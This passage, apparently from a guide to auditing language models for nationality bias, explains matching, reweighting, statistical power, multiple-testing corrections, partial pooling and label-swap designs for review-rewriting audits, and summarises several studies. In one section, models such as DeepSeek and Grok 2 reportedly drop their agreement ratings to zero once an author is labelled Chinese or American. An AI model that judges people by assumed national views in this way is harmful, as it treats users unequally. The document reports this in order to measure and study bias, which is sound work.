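The Mandarin study dealt with differences in place and rating by pairing reviews. It used a collection of 1,403,669 Booking.com reviews by users from Taiwan and Mainland China, 96% of them from Taiwan. The reviews covered hotels in six Asian countries and regions and dated from August 2021 to August 2024. Each pair contained one Taiwanese and one Mainland review of the same hotel, with similar lengths and ratings in the same band: 1–3, 4–7 or 8–10 out of 10. This produced 22,918 pairs, which included about 37% of the Mainland reviews but less than 2% of the Taiwanese ones.

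The researchers then asked six models to guess each reviewer's rating from the text. They presented the reviews in three ways: with the title, praise and criticism labelled; as a plain paragraph; and as a paragraph with those parts in random order. The table shows results for the plain paragraphs. Accuracy is the share of ratings guessed exactly. Squared error is the average of the squared difference between the guess and the true rating, so a guess two points off counts four times as much as a guess one point off.

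| Model | Accuracy, Taiwan | Accuracy, Mainland | Squared error, Taiwan | Squared error, Mainland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 25.0% | 3.32 | 2.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.3% | 19.8% | 2.67 | 2.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 2.49 | 2.15 |
| Llama 3 405B | 30.4% | 32.8% | 3.70 | 3.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.4% | 18.2% | 3.71 | 3.21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 14.5% | 15.0% | 4.14 | 3.62 |

Every model did worse on the Taiwanese reviews. The differences in accuracy were under three points, and those for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B could be chance. But squared error was 7% to 18% lower for Mainland reviews, and all six differences were statistically significant. Labelling the praise and criticism narrowed most of the gaps. With labels, GPT-4o's squared error was almost the same for both groups (2.98 for Taiwan and 3.02 for the Mainland).

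Across all formats and lengths, the researchers made 54 comparisons on each measure. Accuracy differed significantly in 38 comparisons, and 36 of those favoured Mainland reviews. Squared error differed significantly in 47, and 45 of those favoured Mainland reviews. The comparisons overlap because the researchers tested short reviews, long reviews and both together, so they provide less evidence than 54 separate tests would.

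The researchers looked for other explanations. Mainland and Taiwanese reviewers gave almost identical average ratings. Mainland reviews more often mixed in English, emoji or other characters, which should have made them harder for the models. Native speakers judged the Taiwanese reviews slightly better written and a better match for their ratings, but different people judged each set, so one group of judges may have been stricter.

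The Taiwanese reviews may contain fewer clues to their ratings than the Mainland ones, in which case a model could do worse on them without being any worse at Taiwan Mandarin. Ten native speakers, five from Mainland China and five from Taiwan, guessed the ratings of 50 pairs of reviews, all converted to the script they were used to. After the researchers excluded two Taiwanese participants who did very badly, the other eight were right for 37.0% of the Mainland reviews and 28.75% of the Taiwanese ones. That difference is larger than any model's, though eight people and 50 pairs are a small sample.

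The researchers also used Google Translate to turn each review into the other variety and gave both versions to GPT-4o. This keeps the hotel, the guest and the opinion fixed. Translating the Taiwanese reviews into Mainland Mandarin raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, much less than the 2.8-point gap for plain paragraphs. But translation in either direction reduced squared error, so part of the benefit probably came from translation tidying up the text.

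The script of the reviews provides a rare check on the study's location labels, because people in Taiwan normally write in traditional characters and people in Mainland China in simplified ones. Of the reviews labelled Mainland, 8.7% were wholly in traditional characters, while only 0.4% of those labelled Taiwanese were wholly in simplified ones. If all of these were mislabelled and no others were, the observed gaps would be about 91% of the true ones (0.913 + 0.996 − 1). When the researchers kept only the 12,237 pairs in which both reviews were entirely in the expected script, GPT-4o's accuracy gap rose from 2.8 to 3.1 points for plain paragraphs and from 1.6 to 1.7 for labelled ones, but fell from 2.6 to 2.5 for shuffled ones. This is only weak evidence that wrong labels were hiding part of the gap, because the restriction also removed every review with an English word or an emoji.

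The study had models guess ratings, not rewrite reviews. A model that misjudges how satisfied a guest was may be more likely to change her opinion when it polishes her review, but the study didn't test this. An audit of rewriting can still use the study's pairing.

### Matching and reweighting

In a rewriting audit, the researcher has the model rewrite both reviews in each matched pair and subtracts one sentiment shift from the other. The average of these differences is the matched country gap. In the five-star example it is zero, as it should be. With a five-star scale and a large dataset, it is worth requiring identical ratings within each pair. The Mandarin study's middle band can pair a guest who gave a 4 with one who gave a 7, and their stays may have been quite different.

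Matching discards every review without a partner, so the result describes only the kinds of review found in both countries. Reweighting keeps more of the data. The researcher chooses a common mix of ratings, then weights the reviews so that every country has that mix. If the target is 60% five-star reviews, each five-star review from country A gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and each of its other reviews a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2. For country B, the weights are 1.5 and 0.67. Both countries then average 0.60 × −0.10 + 0.40 × 0.05 = −0.04, so the false gap disappears.

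The choice of target mix matters if the bias depends on the rating. Suppose the model treats all five-star reviews alike but raises other reviews by 0.15 if they come from country A and by 0.05 if they don't. The gap is then 0.02 if the target mix has 80% five-star reviews and 0.06 if it has 40%. Giving the gap separately for each rating avoids this problem. Reweighting can't help where a country has no reviews of some kind, and a few reviews with very large weights can dominate an average.

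Neither method corrects for anything the dataset doesn't record. An American at the California park may be a local with an annual pass, while a British visitor has probably spent a year's holiday budget, and the Disneyland data doesn't distinguish between them. An auditor can still calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain a gap. If long-haul visitors' reviews shift by 0.05 more than locals', and their share of reviews is 40 percentage points higher for one country than for another, they produce a gap of 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. That could explain an observed gap of 0.02 but not one of 0.10.

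### When adjusting hides the bias

Adjusting for more variables can hide discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses the Duke Power Company, which from 1955 required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black employees, and the US Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with the work. Comparing only Black and white employees with the same education would have shown a smaller racial gap in promotions, because it would have removed the effect of the discriminatory diploma rule.

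Regional markers are one way a reviewer's country can affect a rewrite, so comparing only reviews with the same markers can hide bias. Suppose a model softens complaints phrased in Indian English, raising reviews with Indian markers by 0.20 and leaving all others unchanged. If 60% of Indian reviews and 5% of American ones contain such markers, the average shifts are 0.12 and 0.01, a gap of 0.11. But among reviews with markers, both countries shift by 0.20, and among those without, neither shifts. An auditor who matched on markers would therefore report no gap, even though the model changed the opinions in Indian reviews far more on average. Matching on markers is useful only for testing whether the model reacts to something besides the language, such as a stated country. Matching on anything measured after rewriting, such as the length of the rewrite, can hide bias in the same way, because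 the model produced it.

Deciding whether to adjust for star ratings is harder, because a request to correct grammar gives the model no reason to soften complaints. Comparing reviews with equal ratings shows whether the model treats equally dissatisfied people alike. The unadjusted gap shows how much the model changes what each country's reviewers told the public. An audit should report both the adjusted and unadjusted gaps, which would be zero and 0.06 in the five-star example.

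Jung and colleagues propose adjusting only for how far the circumstances justified a decision, and tested this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. They used all the recorded information to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared how often police searched people with the same estimated chance. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk, and the difference was substantially larger than in a standard analysis that adjusted for every recorded variable.

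For a grammar edit, the equivalent would be to have experts mark the corrections each review needs, then compare how much the model changed reviews that needed the same number of corrections but came from different countries. The experts would have to know each reviewer's variety of English. Otherwise they might mark "kindly" as a mistake, and its removal would count as a necessary correction.

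## What goes wrong when most reviews come from a few countries?

An audit with correct country labels and well-matched reviews can still mislead if most of the reviews come from a few countries. Its overall averages will mainly reflect how the model rewrites reviews from those countries. It may have so few reviews from other countries that chance alone produces gaps as large as any real bias.

### How uneven the data are

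Across the three Disneyland parks, 14,542 reviews come from the United States, at least 9,011 from the United Kingdom and 4,676 from Australia. Together, these countries account for about two-thirds of the file, and the other 159 locations account for the rest.

Hotel reviews can be even more concentrated in one country. British guests wrote nearly half of the reviews in *515K-Hotel-Reviews-Data-in-Europe*. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2022) collected 32,216 Booking.com reviews of 164 five-star hotels in London for *5-Star Hotel Customer Satisfaction Analysis Using Hybrid Methodology*, and 80.76% of the reviewers were British.

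| Reviewer nationality | European hotels | Share | London five-star hotels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 245,246 | 47.6% | 26,019 | 80.8% |
| United States | 35,437 | 6.9% | 1,002 | 3.1% |
| Australia | 21,686 | 4.2% | 452 | 1.4% |
| Ireland | 14,827 | 2.9% | 395 | 1.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 10,235 | 2.0% | 344 | 1.1% |

In the European file, Saudi Arabia (8,951 reviews), the Netherlands (8,772), Switzerland (8,678), Germany (7,941) and Canada (7,894) come next. The other 217 nationality values average 673 reviews each.

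Those numbers shrink quickly when an auditor looks at only one kind of review. Yoo and colleagues counted scores of 3 or less out of 10 as negative and had 648 such reviews after cleaning. If Australians complained as often as everyone else, about nine of those reviews were Australian, which is too few to show whether a model softens Australian complaints.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Barker and Kazakov partly balanced the Disneyland data by country before they tested whether rewriting hides a reviewer's location. They used 10,000 reviews from ten countries, with 2,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, 1,000 each from Australia and Canada, and 500 from each of the other six. A classifier could therefore reach the 25% baseline accuracy by labelling every review American.

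Three measures expose such a classifier. Its recall (the share of a country's reviews labelled correctly) is 100% for the United States and zero for the other nine countries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the countries' recalls, so every country counts equally, and here it is 10%. Macro-F1 also takes account of precision, or how often a label is right. For each country,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

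and macro-F1 is the average over countries. The all-American classifier has an F1 of 0.40 for the United States and zero elsewhere, so its macro-F1 is 0.04.

A classifier could tell American and British reviews apart perfectly but label every other review as one or the other. Its overall accuracy would be 50%, almost the same as the 50.45% that XGBoost scored on the original reviews, but its balanced accuracy would be 20%. XGBoost may therefore have learned little about the other eight countries. Some of the words that Barker and Kazakov single out are consistent with this. "Queue" appeared in about 13% of British reviews and 1% of American ones, and "employee" in about 3% of American reviews and 0.2% of British ones.

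Overall accuracy also barely changes when recall falls for a country with few reviews. If recall for one of the 500-review countries fell from 50% to zero, overall accuracy would drop by 2.5 points. The same fall in recall for the United States would lower it by 12.5 points. Balanced accuracy would drop by 5 points in both cases.

Counting countries equally makes the result a little noisier. Each of Barker and Kazakov's test sets had 2,000 reviews, with only 100 from each of the smallest countries. A recall of 50% measured on 100 reviews has a margin of error of about ±10 points. Averaging over ten countries cancels out much of that noise, so balanced accuracy would have a margin of about ±2.7 points, compared with ±2.2 for overall accuracy.

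Macro-F1 has a different drawback. It uses precision, which depends on the mix of countries in the test set. If all ten countries supplied equal numbers of reviews, the classifier that always guesses the United States would see its F1 for that country fall from 0.40 to 0.18, even though its guesses would be the same. Balanced accuracy is therefore safer for comparing results across datasets. Whichever metric an audit uses, it should also list each country's recall.

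An average sentiment shift can also hide differences between countries. If a model left British reviews unchanged and made everyone else's 0.10 more favourable, the average shift in the London sample would be 0.019, which looks harmless.

### How small a gap can an audit detect?

Suppose that sentiment shifts vary from review to review with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the gap between two countries, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one sample to another, is

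standard error = 0.4 × √(1/n for A + 1/n for B)

where n is the number of reviews. Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test would find a real gap of the planned size four times out of five, and would give a false alarm one time in twenty if there were no gap. The smallest gap that meets this standard is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power).

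| Reviews from country A | Reviews from country B | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.032 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.055 |
| 2,500 | 30 | 0.21 |
| 250,000 | 30 | 0.20 |

The last two rows show that the country with fewer reviews limits how precise the comparison can be. A hundred times as many reviews from country A barely reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the 30 reviews from country B.

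By the same formula, the smallest detectable gap is about 0.053 between British and Australian guests in the London sample, and about 0.013 between British and Canadian guests in the European file. Both figures assume a standard deviation of 0.4, and a pilot run of a few hundred rewrites would give a better estimate. If the true standard deviation were 0.2, every detectable gap would be half as large. These figures also leave out any uncertainty about the sentiment scorer's own errors.

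Small samples also exaggerate the gaps an audit detects. With 2,500 reviews from one country and 30 from another, a measured gap must be at least 0.144 (1.96 standard errors) to be statistically significant. If the true gap is 0.05, the audit will either miss it or report it at about 2.9 times its real size or more.

### Chance can look like bias

If a model treats reviewers from ten countries exactly alike, the countries' average shifts will still differ by chance. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten equally noisy averages is about 3.1 times the standard error of one average. With 500 reviews per country, that is 3.1 × 0.4/√500, or about 0.055. With 30 reviews per country, it is about 0.22. With 162 countries and 30 reviews from each, it would be about 0.39.

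In *Disneyland*, an online analysis of the Disneyland file, the lowest average star ratings come from Andorra, South Sudan, Suriname and the Turks and Caicos Islands, all at exactly 2.0, while Libya, Cuba, Mali and several others average exactly 5.0. Such round averages suggest one or two reviewers per place, and Ecuador's average of 2.33 could come from three reviews. It would be a mistake to conclude from so few reviews that Libyans like Disneyland more than Andorrans do, and a ranking of countries by sentiment shift invites the same mistake.

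With small samples, even the direction of a measured gap can change. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) measured gender gaps in programs that predict people's occupations. With the smallest training samples, the programs labelled only 41 people in the test set as surgeons, and some samples showed a gap in the opposite direction from most of the others. Part of this variation came from training a new program on each sample, and an audit of one fixed model would avoid that part.

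### Correcting the measured spread

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing differences between groups and found that all six overestimate them. The six include the gap between the highest and lowest groups, and the largest distance between any group and the average, which *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) calls max-gap fairness. Random error spreads the groups' results apart, and these measures count that extra spread as real difference.

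For one of the six, the variance between groups, the excess has a simple formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

An auditor can therefore subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance. With 30 reviews per country, the squared standard error is 0.4²/30, or 0.0053. If the average shifts of ten countries had a variance of 0.0080, the corrected variance would be 0.0027, and the standard deviation would fall from 0.089 to 0.052. When the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero. The method dates from 1954, and researchers who combine the results of many studies have long used it.

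The margin of error also needs a correction. It is often calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from each country's own reviews, with replacement, and recalculates the result. Each country's original average already contains random error, and redrawing adds about as much again. Subtracting the squared standard error once therefore removes only half of the excess caused by these two errors. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" version subtracts nearly twice as much from each redrawn result.

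They tested the three versions on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. A 95% interval should contain the true variance 95% of the time.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real differences, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| No real differences, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Real differences, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
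| Real differences, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When there were no real differences, the uncorrected intervals indicated some in every one of 1,000 simulations.

Lum and colleagues then applied the method to a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and by age in how many high earners the model identified. The double-corrected intervals included zero, but the model may still have worked better for some groups than for others. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data, or about 130 people, and only the high earners among them counted towards this measure.

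No such formula corrects the gap between the highest and lowest countries. An auditor can instead shuffle the country labels among the reviews, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times to see what gaps chance produces with the same number of reviews per country. If the audit compares reviews only within the same place and star rating, the auditor should shuffle labels only within those groups.

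For each small group, *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior assumption. It uses ordinary large-sample tests for big groups. The method compares rates, so it would suit a measure such as the share of reviews that lose a complaint when rewritten. With very few reviews, the choice of prior affects the result, so an audit should try more than one.

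### Downsampling, copying and weighting

Downsampling means discarding reviews from large countries until every country has the same number. It makes a location classifier's accuracy easier to interpret, because always guessing the same one of ten countries then scores 10%. But it is a poor way to measure a country gap, because it makes estimates for the large countries less precise without improving those for the small ones. Cutting Barker and Kazakov's sample to 500 reviews per country would raise the smallest detectable gap between American and British reviewers from 0.032 to 0.071, and between American reviewers and those from a small country from 0.055 to 0.071. Downsampling makes the most sense before rewriting, when each rewrite costs money.

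In survey research, oversampling means deliberately taking a larger share of the available people from small groups. Barker and Kazakov did this when they took equal numbers of reviews from six smaller countries and left out most American reviews. Oversampling improves the estimates for small countries at no extra cost, but the sample no longer has the site's mix of countries, so an overall average needs weights to restore it. It is also limited by the number of reviews that exist from each small country.

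In machine learning, oversampling often means copying texts from groups that have few of them. This can help train a location classifier that would otherwise rarely predict countries with few reviews, provided the researcher sets aside the test reviews before copying. If the researcher copies first, the same review will end up in both the training and test sets, and the classifier can score well by memorizing it.

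An auditor should never include copied reviews when calculating a country gap. If an auditor copied 30 reviews until there were 2,500, the standard error of that country's average would appear to be 0.008 when it was really 0.073. A chance difference would then look like overwhelming evidence of a gap. Having the model rewrite each of the 30 reviews 83 times causes the same error if the auditor counts every rewrite as a separate case. The repeats average out the model's randomness, but the sample still has only 30 reviewers.

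*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake in an audit with about 2 billion data points. It averages the results for each entity (the person, country or other name inserted into the prompts) and tests those averages, so the sample size is the number of entities. A review audit would likewise average the shifts across all rewrites of each review.

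Some datasets already contain duplicate reviews. Ahmad, Sami Ullah and Aslam (2020), in *Understanding the Impact of Customer Reviews on Hotel Rating*, found 526 duplicate records in the European hotel file. That is only 0.1% of the reviews, but a few duplicates could matter for a country with 30 reviews. Generating extra reviews for small countries with a language model would be worse than copying existing ones, because the audit would then test a model on machine-written imitations of, for example, Ghanaian reviewers.

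Weights can balance countries as well as star ratings. An average that counts every review equally shows what happens to a typical review, which in these datasets usually comes from a British or American reviewer. Giving each country equal weight instead shows what happens in a typical country. Either average can be useful, so an audit should state which one it reports.

Giving each country equal weight reduces precision only a little in Barker and Kazakov's sample, where the overall average is about as precise as one from 6,757 equally weighted reviews instead of 10,000. But if the six smallest countries had only 30 reviews each, the average from all 7,180 reviews would be only as precise as one from 493 equally weighted reviews. Weighting also leaves each country's own average unchanged, so it doesn't improve a comparison between two countries.

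### Merging countries or collecting more reviews

Merging countries into regions makes small samples usable. Six countries with 30 reviews each become one region with 180, which lowers the smallest detectable gap between that region and a country with 2,500 reviews from 0.21 to 0.086. But the result then applies only to the region as a whole. If the model raised the sentiment of one country's reviews by 0.20 and left the other five alone, the region's average shift would be 0.033, and the audit would probably not detect it. Shifts in opposite directions within a region could also cancel out.

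Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, warn that researchers often leave out small groups or combine very different ones as "other", and that both can hide harm. In a rewriting audit, it is usually better to merge countries by language than by geography. Singapore and Thailand are close together, but few Thais grow up speaking English, while many Singaporeans do. The auditor should also choose the groups before seeing any results, because with enough possible groupings, one will show a gap by chance.

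Collecting more reviews is the only remedy that adds information about the country with few reviews. Going from 30 to 500 reviews lowers the smallest detectable gap from 0.21 to 0.055. This takes time and money, and the new reviews may differ from the old ones. If they come from another website, the auditor also needs reviews from the country with more reviews on that site, or a difference between the sites will look like a difference between the countries.

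How an auditor divides a fixed budget between countries affects how small a gap the audit can detect. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025), which is about training prediction models, finds that more of the sampling budget should go to groups that have more weight in the objective or noisier estimates, a rule similar to Neyman allocation in survey research. When comparing two countries whose shifts vary equally, an even split is best. With 1,500 reviews from each country, an audit can detect a gap as small as 0.041. Rewriting 2,500 reviews from one country and 500 from the other costs the same, but the smallest gap the audit can detect rises to 0.055.

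If the auditor instead compares nine countries with one reference country, the reference country should have about three times as many reviews as each of the others, since all nine comparisons use it.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps countries separate but pulls their estimates towards the average, and pulls the noisiest ones furthest. In its simplest form,

pooled estimate = average + w × (country's own result − average)

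w = true variance / (true variance + country's squared standard error)

The true variance is the corrected variance between countries. Suppose its square root is 0.05, and a country's measured shift is 0.20 above the average. If the country has 500 reviews, the weight w is 0.89 and the pooled estimate is 0.18 above the average. If it has 30 reviews, w is 0.32 and the estimate is 0.06 above. Judging by the other countries, a real difference of 0.20 would be unusual, and 30 reviews aren't enough to outweigh that.

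Herlihy and colleagues tested this idea on hospital records of diabetes patients. They treated the full set of 73,988 admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from it, dividing each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 people. Three methods that pull the groups' estimates together were substantially more accurate than measuring each group separately, and the improvement was greatest in groups of 25 or fewer.

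Their own method, structured regression, can move a group's estimate towards those of groups that share some of its features. In a review audit, the features might include whether English is an official language and how long the country's reviews are. Kenya's estimate would then be influenced more by Nigeria's results than by Japan's. The method also produced intervals that were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value at least as often. The researchers knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for the two simpler methods.

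Partial pooling is good for estimating many countries at once, but if a model really does treat reviewers from one small country much worse than everyone else, pooling will make the difference look smaller. The audit should show the unpooled result beside the pooled one. It also shouldn't use the spread of the pooled estimates to measure inequality between countries, because pooling reduces that spread by design.

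Four-fifths of the reviews in the London sample are British, so a plain average over all of them would pull the results for Ireland and Australia towards the British result. The simple formula that Herlihy and colleagues tested avoids this by limiting the weight of any large group.

### Testing many countries at once

Ten countries make 45 pairs. If the model treats all ten alike, testing every pair at the 5% level will give 2.25 false alarms on average. With 500 reviews per country, a gap of 0.050 is enough for a single pair to be significant, but the expected gap between the highest and lowest countries is 0.055 by chance. An auditor who picks the two most extreme countries after seeing the results and tests only those will therefore find "bias" more often than not. Using three outcome measures and four prompts would increase the number of tests from 45 to 540, with 27 false alarms expected.

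The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, each test must meet a level of 0.11%, and the smallest detectable gap between countries with 2,500 and 500 reviews rises from 0.055 to 0.080. If the auditor decides in advance to compare nine countries with one reference, the gap rises only to 0.071. Detecting a gap that small with all 45 comparisons would take many more reviews.

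The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a search for countries that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) used it to test which words differed between groups in language models' replies. The correction applied to the words within each comparison but not across the nine subject areas, the models and the other measures, so the paper treats patterns across subject areas as descriptive. It recommends a hierarchical version for future studies. In a review audit, that could mean first testing whether countries differ at all on a measure and, if they do, then testing which ones differ.

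Another option is to look for gaps in one part of the data and confirm them in another. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tested such a method for finding the kinds of task on which language models fail. The researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern found had to be false. In one setting, the first stage reported at least one false pattern in 9.8% of runs, and at least one also passed the check on held-out data in 3.7% of runs. But the method rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 percentage points at the sample sizes studied. Splitting is a poor choice for a country with 30 reviews, since each half could reveal only gaps of about 0.29 or larger.

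Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps easier to miss, so an audit that finds no significant gap should state how large a gap it could have detected. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested language models' decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. It made 36 planned comparisons, and none remained significant after correction. One rating advantage of 0.047 points would have been significant without the correction, and the paper reports it as below the corrected threshold rather than as zero.

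The researchers also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see whether their method would recover them. With the method, they measured an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48 (interval 0.33 to 0.62) and one of 0.10 as 0.08 (interval −0.07 to 0.22), so they couldn't distinguish the smaller difference from zero. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a penalty of the size they were looking for, but the lending and triage data weren't, so it remains open whether the models were biased in those two tasks.

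## Does telling the model the reviewer's country change its output?

A label swap compares each review with itself under different country names, so the auditor doesn't need to match reviews from different countries. It also works for a country with only 30 reviews, because the auditor can attach that country's name to any review. Published experiments of this kind show that naming a country can greatly change how models judge political statements. But those experiments had models rate texts or give advice, and a model may behave differently when it rewrites.

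### Running a label swap

To test a model that polishes reviews for a website, the auditor changes only the line above the review from one version of the prompt to the next.

| Version | Line above the review |
|---|---|
| No label | None |
| True label | "Review by a visitor from India" |
| Other countries | "Review by a visitor from Canada", and so on |
| Placebo | "Review submitted through the main website" |

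The model rewrites every version several times, in a new conversation each time so that no earlier label remains in the prompt. The auditor scores the rewrites, averages the scores for each version of each review, and subtracts one version's average from another's. The original's score drops out of this calculation:

label effect = [s(R(x, A)) − s(x)] − [s(R(x, B)) − s(x)] = s(R(x, A)) − s(R(x, B))

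A review that scores −0.40 might score 0.00 after rewriting with the India label and −0.10 with the Canada label. The label effect is the difference between the two rewrites' scores, +0.10, so an error in scoring the original would not change it.

Comparing the India and Canada labels tests whether the model treats reviewers from the two countries equally. Comparing the true label with no label shows what would change if the site began sending its location column to the model. The placebo shows how much any extra line changes the rewrite. Without it, an auditor who found that adding "a visitor from India" made rewrites warmer couldn't tell whether the country caused the change or whether any line about the review would have.

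Every country label has to go on the same set of reviews. If the India label appeared only on Indian reviews, differences between countries' reviewers could also explain any differences in the output. However, some reviews contradict a false label. If a review labeled "Canada" mentions the flight home to Melbourne, the model may drop the flight or try to explain it. The auditor should leave such reviews out or mask the detail.

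A label can also sound normal for one group and odd for another. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial labels into simple sentences, such as descriptions of occupations, and had models classify the sentiment. Most models misread positive or neutral sentences as negative unusually often when the sentences mentioned white people. The researchers suspect this is because American writers usually don't mention white people's race, so a phrase like "a white cartoonist" is rare in the models' training text.

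That explanation is a conjecture, and they tested race rather than nationality. But "a visitor from the United States" may be similarly unusual on an American website. A plain field such as "Location: United States" is probably safer, because review sites often print one for every reviewer.

### Swapping the language variety

A variety swap changes the variety of English a review is written in, without stating the reviewer's country. For example, "Kindly carry your own water, prices inside are very high" becomes "Please bring your own water, prices inside are very high". Both versions contain the same complaint about prices. If the model keeps the complaint in one rewrite and turns it into a money-saving tip in the other, the variety of English has affected how the model treats the reviewer's opinion.

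Speakers of both varieties should prepare the pairs and check that the two reviews in each pair mean the same thing. The auditor then compares the two rewrites. Comparing the change in sentiment from each original to its rewrite would be riskier, because a sentiment scorer may score one of the originals wrongly.

The variety swap is the more relevant test for a site that never sends location data to the model, since regional markers can indicate a reviewer's country without a label. A site that does send the data needs both tests. The auditor can also combine them by putting a Canadian label on a review in Indian English, which shows whether the model reacts to a mismatch between label and dialect.

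### Which nationalities did models mark down?

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) used 4,800 short statements of opinion on 24 topics, including vaccination mandates, climate policy and Taiwan's sovereignty. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large each wrote 1,200 of the statements.

Each model then rated its agreement with every statement on a scale from 0 to 1, under ten conditions. One condition gave no source. The others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models. This produced 192,000 ratings.

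When the models were given no source, they agreed with nearly every statement. The average rating was above 0.90 for every combination of the model that wrote the statements and the model that rated them. Statements about Taiwan were an exception, and DeepSeek's average rating for those written by Grok 2 was only 0.56.

All four models gave lower ratings when the prompt said the author was from China. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points out of 100 across all topics. On international politics, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. The University of Zurich's summary of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, mentions a reduction of up to 75% for DeepSeek on such topics, which is far above the average.

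Some individual ratings fell sharply. DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence 0.85 when the author was described as "a person" and 0 when the author was described as "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China Principle, the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is part of China.

Chinese authors also received lower ratings overall than American and French ones, but the pattern varied by topic. On healthcare, the models rated American authors lower instead, and Grok 2 showed the largest drop. It rated a statement supporting universal public healthcare 0.95 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", explaining that the view didn't fit the American system. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral rated statements between one and two points lower when they were attributed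 to an American and about one point higher when they were attributed to a Chinese author. Chinese authors received no visible penalty on environmental topics.

Describing the author as "an LLM" lowered DeepSeek's average by only 0.5 points, less than a tenth of the drop for "a person from China", so the presence of a label can't by itself explain the larger drop.

Germani and Spitale attribute the drops to an assumption that people agree with their government, rather than to hostility towards Chinese people. On this account, a model gives a statement a lower rating when it doesn't match what someone from that country is expected to believe. Theme park reviews should then be mostly unaffected, because few governments take positions on theme parks. But assumptions about national taste could have a similar effect. For example, a model might tone down an Indian visitor's complaint about spicy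 food because Indians are assumed to like it.

### Career advice for immigrants

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about careers to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B. They asked each question as eight different users, described as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. They call the last distinction "nationality", but the prompts didn't name any country of origin.

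Neither model refused to answer anyone. The table shows the average VADER sentiment of the advice.

| Described user | GPT-4, US-born | GPT-4, immigrant | Llama, US-born | Llama, immigrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older woman | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Older man | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Younger woman | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Younger man | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Averaged over the four rows, advice to immigrants scored 0.03 lower from GPT-4 and 0.02 lower from Llama, but the individual differences go in both directions. Only one of the largest gaps the paper lists is between users who differ in nationality alone. In that case, GPT-4's advice to older men was 0.11 more positive if they were US-born, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.171).

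The listed gaps that reached significance all involve a difference in age and gender, and even those are weak evidence. The researchers compared 28 pairs of users on four measures for two models, in 224 tests. About 11 of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and the researchers didn't correct for this. They also collected only one answer per prompt and had no paraphrase baseline. They describe the results as exploratory.

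### Native and non-native English in peer review

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) changed the English without saying anything about the author, as in a variety swap. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine learning papers twice, once with features that linguists associate with native academic English and once with features of non-native English. Both versions were grammatical, but the native one had a wider vocabulary and more varied phrasing. For example, one native version had "rests on two central properties" where the non-native version had "is based on two main properties".

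Six models then reviewed both versions of each paper and gave them a score from 1 to 10.

| Reviewing model | Native version scored higher | Non-native version scored higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 21% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% | 19% | 57% |
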